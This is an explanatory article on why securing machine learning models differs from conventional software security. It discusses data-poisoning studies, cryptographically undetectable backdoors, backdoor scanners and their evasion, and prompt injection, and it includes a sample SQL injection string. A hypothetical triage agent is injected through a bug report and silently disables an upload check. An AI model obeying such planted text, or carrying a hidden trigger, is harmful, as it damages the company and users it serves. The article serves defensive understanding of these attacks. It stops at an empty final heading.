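# Why securing machine learning models differs from conventional cybersecurity

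## What does conventional security assume about software, and how is a model different?

Cybersecurity means protecting computers, and the information on them, from people who would read, change or disable them without permission. It developed around software that programmers write by hand. A machine learning model is also a program, but its behaviour comes from numbers a computer learned from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Companies now build models into products that handle private information and act on it, so their security staff have to work out which older methods also work for models.

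*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety, which concerns accidental harm, from security, which concerns deliberate attack. A model that gives wrong medical advice because of insufficient training has a safety problem, whereas one that an attacker has steered into giving the same advice has a security problem. The harm to the patient may be identical, but an attacker searches for weaknesses and tries again after each failure.

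### What security protects, and how

In an ordinary web application, such as an online shop, customers use a browser to reach a program on the shop's server, which answers them and keeps records in a database. Security specialists sort what can go wrong under three headings. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read information, so one customer cannot see another's orders. Integrity means that only authorised people can change information, so a shopper cannot lower the price of a television before paying. Availability means that authorised people can use the system when they need it, so the shop stays open even while somebody floods it with fake requests.

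In their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder listed the violations that match this scheme: unauthorised release, modification and denial of use. Their examples of denial of use included firing a bullet into the computer. They also pointed out that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user, which is still a complication today.

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to cause one of these harms. Suppose the shop's search box pastes whatever a customer types into a database command. Someone who types part of a database command instead of a product name might then get back every customer's address. A patch is a change to software that removes a known flaw. In this case, the shop's programmer rewrites the lines that build the command so that the database treats the typed words only as a search term. *Guide to Enterprise Patch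 Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes patching as preventive maintenance and a cost of doing business.

The search box lies on a trust boundary, a point where data from a less trusted source enters a more trusted component and needs checking. The shop has another where the order form arrives from the customer's browser. The customer could have edited the form, so the server has to look up the price itself.

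In their 1975 tutorial, Saltzer and Schroeder pictured protection as a wall around each object worth guarding, with a door and a guard who compares something he knows with something the visitor possesses. In a computer, the visitor usually presents a credential: a password, a key or an access token (a string that grants whoever presents it access to a service). The shop's own program also has one, the password it uses to log in to the database. A secret is any value that must stay confidential. Credentials are the main kind, and they work for anyone who has a copy. Saltzer and Schroeder compare this to a vault of diamonds, where the combination gives access to all of them.

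A user's or program's privileges are what it may read, change or run. The rule of least privilege gives each component only the access its task needs. In an online shop, for example, the part that displays products can read the catalogue but not the payment records. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that the rule limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit if someone misuses a privilege. The modern definition in NIST's glossary entry *least privilege* is close to theirs and explicitly covers processes that act on a user's behalf.

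### Three assumptions

Behind these practices stand three assumptions about software.

A program is a list of instructions, and someone who wants to know what it will do can read them. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms to be small so that people could inspect them line by line. This inspection is necessary because normal use does not reveal a mistake that opens an unwanted path to data, since normal users do not look for such paths.

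Programmers can fix a flaw at its source. Once a programmer finds and replaces the faulty lines in the shop's search box, that flaw is gone from every copy that receives the patch.

Designers of conventional software know beforehand what a component is for, so they can list the access it needs and refuse everything else. The 1975 tutorial recommends starting from no access and requiring a justification for each permission, because a mistake in such a system tends to lock out a legitimate user, who complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets someone in unnoticed.

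None of the three assumptions has ever held perfectly. Saltzer and Schroeder conceded that no one knew how to build a system without flaws, and reported that penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems had all ended with users gaining unauthorized access. Part of the trouble is that security is a negative requirement, so proving it means showing that every possible threat has been anticipated. They offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A fair comparison therefore sets models against real software, much of which is patched late and run by people who have not read its code, rather than against an ideal program.

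### How a model is made and run

The simplest models to understand are classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. A toy spam filter might compute

score = 0.9 × (number of links) + 0.4 × (number of exclamation marks) − 2

and mark a message as spam when the score is above zero. A message with two links and one exclamation mark scores 0.2 and goes to the spam folder; with one link it scores −0.7 and gets through. The numbers 0.9, 0.4 and −2 are the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does.

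An algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights. Training starts with arbitrary weights and a collection of messages that people have already labelled as spam or not, called the training data. The algorithm computes a message's score, compares it with the label, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, repeating this over many examples. Programmers write the algorithm and the general form of the calculation, but the values of the weights come from the training data. Large models have billions of weights in long chains of calculations, where a single number rarely corresponds to anything as easy to understand as a count of links.

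Training can therefore give a model behaviour that nobody intended. Shukla, Parada and Pearlson (2021), in *Cybersecurity Management of AI Systems*, describe a skin cancer classifier that labelled every image containing ruler markings as melanoma. Its code didn't mention rulers, but most pictures of malignant lesions in its training data included one, and the ruler was easier to detect than the differences between lesions. AI Sweden's *Understanding AI security* says that security flaws in traditional software are typically in the code, while those in machine learning often come from the data, the learning process or the mathematics of the model.

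Using a finished model is called inference. The weights normally stay fixed, and the computer combines them with a new input to produce an output. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes one exception, continual learning, in which operators keep training a model after deploying it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance* reports the agency's warning that every new version then needs a new security assessment, which could mean several assessments a day.

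A language model continues a text by predicting the next piece of it. The pieces are text tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text tokens x₁ to xₙ, the model computes a probability for every candidate that could come next:

P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Given "The capital of France is", a trained model assigns a high probability to "Paris" as the next token. A surrounding program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The main stage of training needs no human labels, because the right answer is the token that actually came next in the text. Developers then train the model further on examples of requests and good responses, so that it answers questions rather than just continuing text.

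The context is all the text that a language model receives for one response. It may include the developer's instructions, the user's question, a document the user attached and the output of other programs. The model receives all of it as a single sequence of tokens. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text in the context to make the model follow their instructions.

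A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, a developer connects it to tools, such as a command line or an email account, and describes in the context how to request them. An ordinary program checks the model's output for requests in the agreed form. When it finds one, it carries out the request, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. A language model that uses tools in this way to act over several steps is called an agent.

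Many of the early attacks on models targeted classifiers. Shukla and colleagues describe one in which researchers at the security company McAfee altered the "3" on a 35 mile-per-hour sign. A person would still read the sign as 35, but a Tesla Model S read it as 85. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks, that predictive systems, which include classifiers, still dominated industrial use. Most of the recent evidence on model security nevertheless concerns language models, especially agents. Results for one kind of model do not automatically hold for the other. A road-sign classifier, for example, has no instructions for an attacker to override and does not run commands.

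### Three properties that strain the assumptions

Conventional security has three goals, confidentiality, integrity and availability, and all three apply to models. NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) states that attackers or researchers had by then compromised each of them in machine learning systems. The argument that models need different treatment is about how to protect them, and it rests on three properties.

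Opacity is the difficulty of telling from a model's weights what the model will do. An NCSC research lead, named only as Kate S in Infosecurity Magazine, says software security relies on understanding how a component works, which is hard with machine learning because the model's internal logic depends on data. Opacity also makes models hard to repair, since a programmer cannot replace a faulty line that nobody can find. Shukla and colleagues quote a 2019 paper by Marcus Comiter, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, which held that the problems behind attacks on AI "cannot be 'fixed' or 'patched'". They also interviewed 20 people at 15 organisations, and one interviewee asked how an operator should tell a system that is "just acting up" from one that is under attack. The interviews show what practitioners worried about in 2021, but not how often the worry is justified.

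Privileged access is a different kind of property because it comes from developers' choices, not from the weights. Developers connect language models to private data and to tools with real-world consequences, and an agent meant to handle unforeseen situations is hard to confine to a short list of permissions. Security engineers have long known a related problem called the confused deputy, in which someone without access tricks a privileged program into using its access on their behalf.

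Models expose secrets partly because of their design and partly because of how people use them. Passwords and keys can enter a model's context while it works. They can also be in its training data, parts of which the model may memorise and later reproduce. Vassilev and colleagues accordingly list both the training data and the data a running model can access as places from which an attacker might extract sensitive information. In either case, a credential may end up somewhere that its owner's list of authorised users does not cover.

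Writers on AI security disagree about how much of this is new. Shukla and colleagues concluded that organisations cannot secure AI systems the way they secure traditional ones. Martin R, in *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, an NCSC post from 2023, stressed that the fundamentals of cybersecurity still apply and that no model exists in isolation. Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) guidance gives this second view some support. It counts training data, the model, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services among the components of an AI system, and conventional security already deals with several of these.

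### An example: the triage agent

A hypothetical company sells a photo application and keeps its code in a private repository, which stores the program's files and the history of every change. The company also runs a public page where anyone can report a bug. It receives so many reports that it has set up an agent to triage them, sorting them by urgency and dealing with the simple ones.

Suppose a user reports a crash whenever she uploads a picture with a very long file name. Her report enters the agent's context after the company's instructions. The model requests a search for the upload code, and the surrounding program runs the search and adds the result to the context. In the same way, the model runs a test that reproduces the crash, edits the faulty file, reruns the test and saves the change to the repository. The agent can therefore read and write the company's private code and run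 commands. It can also reach the internet, which it uses to download software libraries and read their documentation.

Two of these steps require credentials. The agent has an access token for the repository and a cloud key, which gives access to the company's account with the firm that rents it computers and storage. The agent uses the cloud key to start machines for its tests. Both credentials are in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. The online shop's program might get its database password the same way, from a variable named DATABASE_PASSWORD. Programmers like this arrangement because it keeps credentials out of source files that many colleagues can open, and lets them change a password without editing the code.

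When the agent starts work, the access token and the cloud key are in the environment of the program that runs its commands, not in the model's context. Each command normally inherits a copy of that environment. When the agent saves a change, the repository software reads the access token from its copy, so nobody has to type it.

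## Can a model be inspected the way code can?

The photo company's triage agent consists of two pieces of software, a model and a surrounding program of perhaps a few hundred lines. Suppose the company downloaded an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. Before the security staff give the agent an access token and a cloud key, they want to know whether either piece hides something harmful. They know how to check the program, but they have much less to guide them in checking the model.

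### What inspection finds in ordinary code

In a code review, a second programmer reads a change before it takes effect. A reviewer of the online shop's search function would see the line that pastes a customer's words into a database command, and would probably recognise the mistake. Review can also catch sabotage. Suppose an employee adds a line that skips the password check whenever the username is "guest-7741". The line does nothing in normal use, but anyone who opens the file can read it, and it has no innocent explanation.

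Static analysis tools do part of this work by examining code without running it. A typical analyser labels whatever the customer typed as untrusted, follows it through each step of the code, and raises an alarm if it can reach a database command unchecked. Because the analyser follows paths through the code, one alarm can cover millions of possible search terms. These tools miss some flaws and raise false alarms, and computer scientists have proved that no tool can answer such questions correctly for every program.

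Programmers can also use a tool called a diff to list the lines that changed between two versions of a program. If the company trusts last month's version of a library, its reviewer only has to read the changed lines, which might be forty out of two hundred thousand.

These methods work because each line of code means something on its own. So does each weight in the toy spam filter, where a reader could object that 0.9 per link was too high. A reviewer can print every weight in a large model and follow the arithmetic exactly, but would rarely have grounds to approve or reject a single one. An analyst also learns little from tracing untrusted text through a language model, because any text token in the context can influence the output, and a stranger's bug report takes the same route as the company's instructions. A diff is no more useful, because further training can shift billions of weights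 slightly, and the list of changes would not show which behaviour had changed.

In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) count opacity among the core properties that distinguish AI systems from traditional software. They add that common software vulnerabilities tend to come from specific, isolated mistakes, such as failing to check input, whereas a model's failure may stem from pieces of data whose effect only shows much later.

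Researchers have built partial substitutes, mostly to look for backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase, is present. The closest to static analysis is a method from Khilar (2026), *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, which computes a statistic from the weights of models that have been trained further for a particular purpose. Without running the model, the method could rank a token from the trigger phrase first in the whole vocabulary. Khilar then tested the method against an attacker who knew which weights the statistic covers and trained around them. The method recovered the trigger in 0 of 16 cases, and evading it had no downside for the attacker.

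*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) offers the nearest counterpart to a code diff. It compares activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes while processing an input, instead of weights. Unlike a code diff, which covers the whole program, this comparison covers only the inputs that somebody has run.

### What interpretability research can establish

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. One of its simplest tools is the probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. It has the same form as the toy spam filter, but adds up activations instead of links and exclamation marks.

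*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model with a deliberate backdoor. The model behaved normally when its context gave the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gave 2024. Using a probe, the researchers distinguished the two cases with an AUROC above 99%, although they had fitted the probe without examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would give 50%.

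That number is impressive, but the probe solves a narrower problem than the photo company's. It detects when the backdoor activates, which helps someone monitoring a running agent, but it does not reveal the trigger in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats detecting activation and finding the trigger as different problems. It also warns that the probe's signal may disappear in another family of models, or if an attacker has trained the backdoor to evade a known probe.

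A method can also detect a behaviour without explaining it. The survey notes that probing cannot support claims about causes, and *LLM Forensics* (2026) gives an example from models of 1 billion and 8 billion weights, in which a fixed trigger made the model continue English text in French or German. The study used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, each meant to correspond to one recognisable thing. Some features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change of language. Removing certain other features suppressed the change.

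As of 2026, researchers can often detect a behaviour they already know about, and can sometimes locate and disable parts of its mechanism, but they cannot certify that an unfamiliar model has no hidden behaviour.

### From training data to weights

If nobody can read a model's weights, an inspector might try reading its training data instead. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the datasets behind language models as too large for humans to scrutinise. Even a modestly sized model, with 13 billion weights, might learn from 260 billion tokens of text. Someone reading 300 tokens a minute, without sleep, would need about 1,650 years to finish.

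Attackers can exploit this through data poisoning, planting examples in training data to change what the model learns. Earlier research usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. If so, large models would be relatively safe, because even 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could plant.

Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and generally gave larger models proportionally more data. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. Each document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random gibberish. They trained every configuration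 three times, producing 72 models in total.

The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, a score for how hard a text is to predict, which is high for gibberish. They counted an increase of 50 as noticeable damage. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. In the 13-billion-weight model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

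Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, which is a nuisance at worst, because they could measure it without the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive such training. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They also tested a more harmful behaviour by poisoning a later stage of training, planting a trigger that made an existing 8-billion-weight model comply with dangerous requests. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

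Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, take the 2025 result to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a language model of any size, although the experiments stopped at 13 billion weights. They also report a case outside the laboratory. In 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator reportedly planted text in public code repositories that ended up in the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, and let users bypass its safety rules. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote.

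Planting a document on the web does not guarantee that a developer will train on it. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for comments left on public web pages, using simulated comments so as not to interfere with real sites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a large sample of pages. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters that developers use to remove low-quality text. Multiplying the three gives

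0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. The attack is probably harder than this estimate suggests, because their comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the poisoned documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 text tokens.

Studies from 2026 have also tested whether poison survives later training, with conflicting results on the effect of model size. Graf and colleagues used poison that biased models towards one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean training as assistants, their smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse in models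 trained as command-line agents. The backdoor made the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. With 0.1% of the data poisoned and an ordinary-looking string as the trigger, the agent with 4 billion weights issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the agent with 0.6 billion.

The results may conflict because the two studies used different kinds of poison. A general preference between companies can come up in ordinary training conversations, which may overwrite it, but clean training never affects a behaviour that needs a trigger. Nobody has tested this explanation, and both studies used models far smaller than commercial ones.

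In a test with much less poisoned data, Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger, which had worked less well from the start. The 4-billion-weight agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Those documents contained roughly 500,000 text tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish. Making an agent attack its user seems to take considerably more poisoned data than making a model produce gibberish, so 250 documents is a poor estimate of how many a dangerous backdoor would need.

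### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A company that trains models for others controls the whole training process, so it can hide a backdoor much more thoroughly than someone who poisons web pages and controls only a tiny part of the training. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can tell any customer how to change an application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it.

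To state this precisely, call the honestly trained classifier h and the dishonest one h̃, and let each output +1 for approval or −1 for refusal. Given any application x, the holder of the key can quickly compute a nearly identical application x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test D gives almost the same results on both classifiers:

|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]| is negligible.

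A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A difference is negligible if it shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. The definition therefore does not rule out a test that would take longer than the age of the universe.

Whether a test can detect a backdoor depends heavily on what the tester can examine. In a black-box test, the bank can only submit applications and see the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a dishonest trainer can use digital signatures to give any model a backdoor that this kind of test can't detect. A signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message, but anyone with the matching public key can check. The trainer builds such a check into the classifier, which reverses its answer when the fine details of an application contain a valid signature.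 To find such an application by testing, the bank would have to forge a signature.

In the white-box version, the bank also receives the weights and the training data. This guarantee is stronger because someone who has the weights can also run every black-box test, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for random Fourier features, a method in which the classifier's first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only what comes after it. The dishonest trainer uses the honest algorithm on the honest data but draws the random numbers so that they conceal a pattern. An efficient test that could spot the pattern would also solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. Cryptographers believe that no efficient method can solve this problem, because such a method would also solve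 problems about lattices (grids of points in many dimensions) that they have long considered hard. The researchers gave a similar proof for a simple neural network, based on a different assumption.

This result shows what a dishonest trainer could do, but it gives no reason to think that any model in use has such a backdoor. The models in the white-box proof also differ greatly from those that companies deploy. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof applies to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, which gives the test a clear standard for clean weights. Language models have many layers and no such known distribution. Other researchers have extended white-box undetectability to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, but that technique remains impractical. A newer proof covers trained image classifiers,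 but *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) objects that it compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original to which the trainer has added noise, rather than with the original itself.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) describe another weakness in the random Fourier features construction, which they credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing out. Someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as those the key's owner finds, so the key gives no advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues built a backdoor whose key does give an advantage, in networks with many layers, and proved that even someone with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish those networks from networks without a backdoor. Their proof requires a first layer of fixed random numbers and restricts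 the layers after it. The key lets its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as almost the same, which is a weaker power than choosing the model's output.

Defenders have some theoretical advantage against attackers who can only poison data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels or responses attached to its training examples. The attacker has a rule that decides which inputs count as triggers, and training has to teach the model this rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore learn the rule through the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker cannot plant it either. Kaneko's experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with this. However, the defender needs examples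 of the trigger, and a company that has just downloaded a model has none.

### How well a scanner works in practice

A scanner can still catch ordinary backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one that needs the model's weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. It works because models tend to memorise some of their training data. Given only the markers that normally open a conversation, a backdoored model often reproduces fragments of the examples an attacker used to plant the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects these fragments, picks out recurring strings, and tests each as a possible trigger by running the model on it.

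It then looks for two side effects. A trigger tends to make the model's output much more predictable. It also distorts attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the context influences the next text token, so that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Microsoft also found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour, whereas a programmer's "guest-7741" would not work with a digit missing. This makes the search easier, because it does not always have to recover the whole trigger.

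AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 models (88%) whose backdoor produced a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Six more models had a backdoor that made them write insecure code, which varies from one response to the next. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of these six.

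Microsoft's researchers planted these backdoors themselves, and real attackers can read about the scanner and adapt. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one of the scanner's premises on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter, which has no fixed wording. The model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. The test did not include the full scanner, but if the model leaks so little, the scanner's later steps have almost nothing to analyse. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several. The scanner cannot repair a model it flags, so the practical response is to discard the model.

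### What a clean test shows

The photo company might decide to skip inspection and just test the agent thoroughly. Suppose the staff run it on 3,000 old bug reports and it never misbehaves. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a run satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

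because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 3,000 tests this comes to 0.1%. The staff can be 95% confident that the agent fails on fewer than one report in a thousand. With 200 reports a day, that still allows a failure every five days.

The same arithmetic applies to the scanner's record of no false alarms. The approximation is rough for only 13 models, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 21% for the false alarm rate. A company that scanned thousands of clean models might therefore still get hundreds of false alarms.

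More important for security, the bound holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the tests, which here means future reports from ordinary users who resemble past ones. An attacker who has planted a trigger will put it in a report on purpose. If the trigger is a sequence of five text tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10²⁵ possible sequences, and 3,000 old reports almost certainly don't contain it. The failure rate can therefore be close to 100% on the attacker's reports even when it is practically zero on everyone else's.

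Hu and colleagues found that their poisoned agents issued the attacker's command in 0.0% of samples on a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger. Before their training as agents, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models had averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean one, so a buyer comparing test scores would have had no reason to prefer the clean model.

Tests can miss special cases in ordinary software too, which is why Saltzer and Schroeder wanted people to read protection mechanisms line by line. No plausible set of tests would include the username "guest-7741", but a reviewer can see the line of code that checks for it and ask why it is there. Testers cannot see which special cases a model contains, so they cannot tell which ones their tests have missed.

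### Is closed-source software any different?

Most companies run programs whose source code they have never seen, because the seller keeps it private and delivers only a binary, a file of instructions for the processor. Sinha and colleagues concede that such software can be a black box too, so opacity to the customer is not new.

Binaries are still easier to analyse than weights. A reverse engineer translates a binary back into a readable list of instructions, each with a documented meaning. The work is slow, and developers can deliberately make it harder, but the program keeps the structure its programmers gave it. The secret username would normally survive as a comparison followed by a jump past the password check. An analyst with a model's weights can also list every operation, but these are multiplications and additions that look much the same whether or not the model has a backdoor.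 The developer of a closed-source program can also read its source code, and a large customer can insist on an audit, but a model's developer has no readable version to show an auditor.

Software companies also rely on signing. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a private key, and the customer checks the signature with the public key. This works for models as well as programs. If the photo company verifies the signature on its download, it knows the file is identical to the one the key's holder signed, so nobody swapped the weights on the way. But it learns nothing about the training data or how the model will behave. If an attacker poisoned the data before training, the developer's signature on the poisoned model is still valid. Separately, attackers can hide ordinary malicious code in model files, and a signature doesn't show that a file is safe to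 open.

A signature does not prove that a program or a model is harmless, but software can sometimes be checked further. If the source code is public, an outsider can rebuild the program and check that the result matches the signed file bit for bit, which ties the signature to code people can read. Doing this for a model would mean repeating the training, which can cost millions of dollars and usually produces slightly different weights because parallel hardware varies the order of its arithmetic. Even an exact match would only confirm that the model came from a particular dataset, which is too large for people to read.

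Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a mathematical alternative, in which the trainer proves to the customer that it ran the agreed algorithm correctly. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because their white-box backdoor required tampering only with those. It only helps a customer who can specify the algorithm, which a bank that hires a firm for its expertise cannot do.

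Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that their backdoor, a hidden pattern that gives a trainer secret control over a model, could also establish who trained the model, because nobody else could efficiently produce the key. This would work even without a signed file, though so far only for the restricted networks that their proof covers.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers keep auditable records of what data they used and where it came from. If someone later discovers that a website was hostile, the developer can look up which models learned from it. The records are less useful for finding poison, because when an attacker leaves a comment on a respectable cooking site, the record correctly lists the cooking site as the source. Banerjee and Aarne argue that this kind of poison leaves no obvious trace in the finished model, whereas security tools can flag a change to code. Microsoft's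 scanner can detect traces of some backdoors, but it misses 5 of 41, so it cannot replace records or trust in whoever trained the model.

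## Can a flaw in a model be patched?

If somebody finds a flaw in the photo company's model, the security staff will want a patch. Replacing a few lines of code completely fixes the flaw in the online shop's search box. Security specialists call that flaw SQL injection, after SQL, the usual language for database commands. Prompt injection is similar in name and effect, since in both cases an outsider's text ends up working as a command. But the fix for SQL injection depends on something a language model lacks.

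### How a parameterised query works

Suppose the shop's program builds each search command by pasting the customer's words between two quotation marks. A customer who types *lamp* produces this command:

SELECT name, price FROM products WHERE name = 'lamp'

The database software first parses the command, which means working out from the grammar which parts are instructions and which are values. The quotation marks identify *lamp* as a value. Now suppose a customer types *lamp' OR 'a' = 'a* instead. The command becomes:

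SELECT name, price FROM products WHERE name = 'lamp' OR 'a' = 'a'

The customer's first quotation mark closes the value early, so the parser reads OR as part of the command. Since 'a' always equals 'a', every product meets the condition and the database returns the whole table. Longer inputs of the same kind can reach other tables, including the one with customers' addresses.

A parameterised query keeps the customer's words away from the parser. The programmer writes the command once, with a placeholder where the search term will go:

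SELECT name, price FROM products WHERE name = ?

The program first sends this template to the database, which parses it as an instruction to return the products whose name equals a value supplied later. The program then sends the customer's text. Because parsing is already over, the database can only compare that text with product names. The hostile input makes it search for a product named exactly *lamp' OR 'a' = 'a*, and it finds none.

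This protects the query against every possible input, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. The programmer doesn't need a list of dangerous phrases, and customers can still search for lamps. Programmers have to use the fix in every query, since one forgotten query can leave the database exposed. But each forgotten query is a mistake in a specific line, and the same change repairs it.

### Why a language model has no placeholder

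The triage agent's model receives the company's instructions and a stranger's bug report as one sequence. If the instructions take up the first 400 text tokens and the report takes up the next 300, the model computes

P(x₇₀₁ | x₁, x₂, …, x₇₀₀).

All 700 text tokens enter the same calculation. No parser first decides which of them are commands, so there is no later stage at which the report could be added safely.

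Developers mark where outside text begins and ends in the context, and they train models to give the developer's instructions priority. These markers resemble the placeholders in a database query, but the database separates commands from data with code that works the same way for every input. A marker is itself made of text tokens, and its effect depends on what the model learned from examples.

A complete separation would also make the agent useless. A database only has to compare a search term with some names, but the agent has to act on a bug report, for example by choosing which file to open. Even honest reports contain instructions, such as "upload a picture with a very long name, then press Save", which the agent should follow to reproduce the crash. A placeholder can't distinguish these from hostile instructions, because the difference is in their purpose.

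### The NCSC argument

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post that NCSC published in December 2025, warned security professionals against treating the two flaws as versions of the same thing. His argument has four premises:

1. SQL injection and several other serious flaws arise when a system handles data as if it were instructions.
2. Their fixes work because the underlying system processes instructions and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation.
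3. A language model has no such difference inside it. It only predicts the next text token from the text so far.
4. The available defences, such as detecting attacks, training models to prioritise instructions and marking outside text as data, therefore try to add a distinction to a technology that doesn't have one.

He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. He says developers should instead reduce the chance of an attack and the damage it can do, and treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged component that outsiders may always be able to trick. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, he says, the system may be a poor use for a language model.

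The premises establish that language models offer no guarantee of the kind a parameterised query gives, but they leave open how rare successful attacks could become. A model could in principle learn to distinguish instructions from data so well that attacks almost never work. David C allows for this, writing only that there is "a good chance" the flaw will never have a proper fix.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, agrees about the cause. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, describes attacks on agents as the latest form of an old computer security problem, the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. On this account, engineers have seen this confusion before but now cannot remove it.

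### A hostile bug report

Security specialists call prompt injection indirect when the attacker's text arrives in a document, web page or message that the model processes for somebody else. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden sentence telling the recruiter's software to approve the CV.

The triage agent is open to the same attack because anyone can file a bug report. Suppose a stranger reports a genuine crash in the upload code. Further down in the report, the stranger adds a request, written to look like company policy, for one more change to the same file. The change would switch off the check that stops users from uploading programs disguised as photographs.

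The surrounding program adds the report to the context, as it does with every report. The model requests the upload code, which is the right file for the crash. When it writes the repair, the passage about company policy has made the extra change a likely continuation, so the model includes it. The edit request is correctly formed and the agent has permission to edit the file, so the surrounding program carries it out. The agent then correctly reports that it fixed the crash and that the tests passed.

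A programmer who investigates will find no faulty line in the surrounding program, because all of it worked as intended. The decision to include the extra change came from the model's weights. The staff could block the exact wording of the passage, but the stranger can phrase the same request in countless other ways.

### How often attacks succeed

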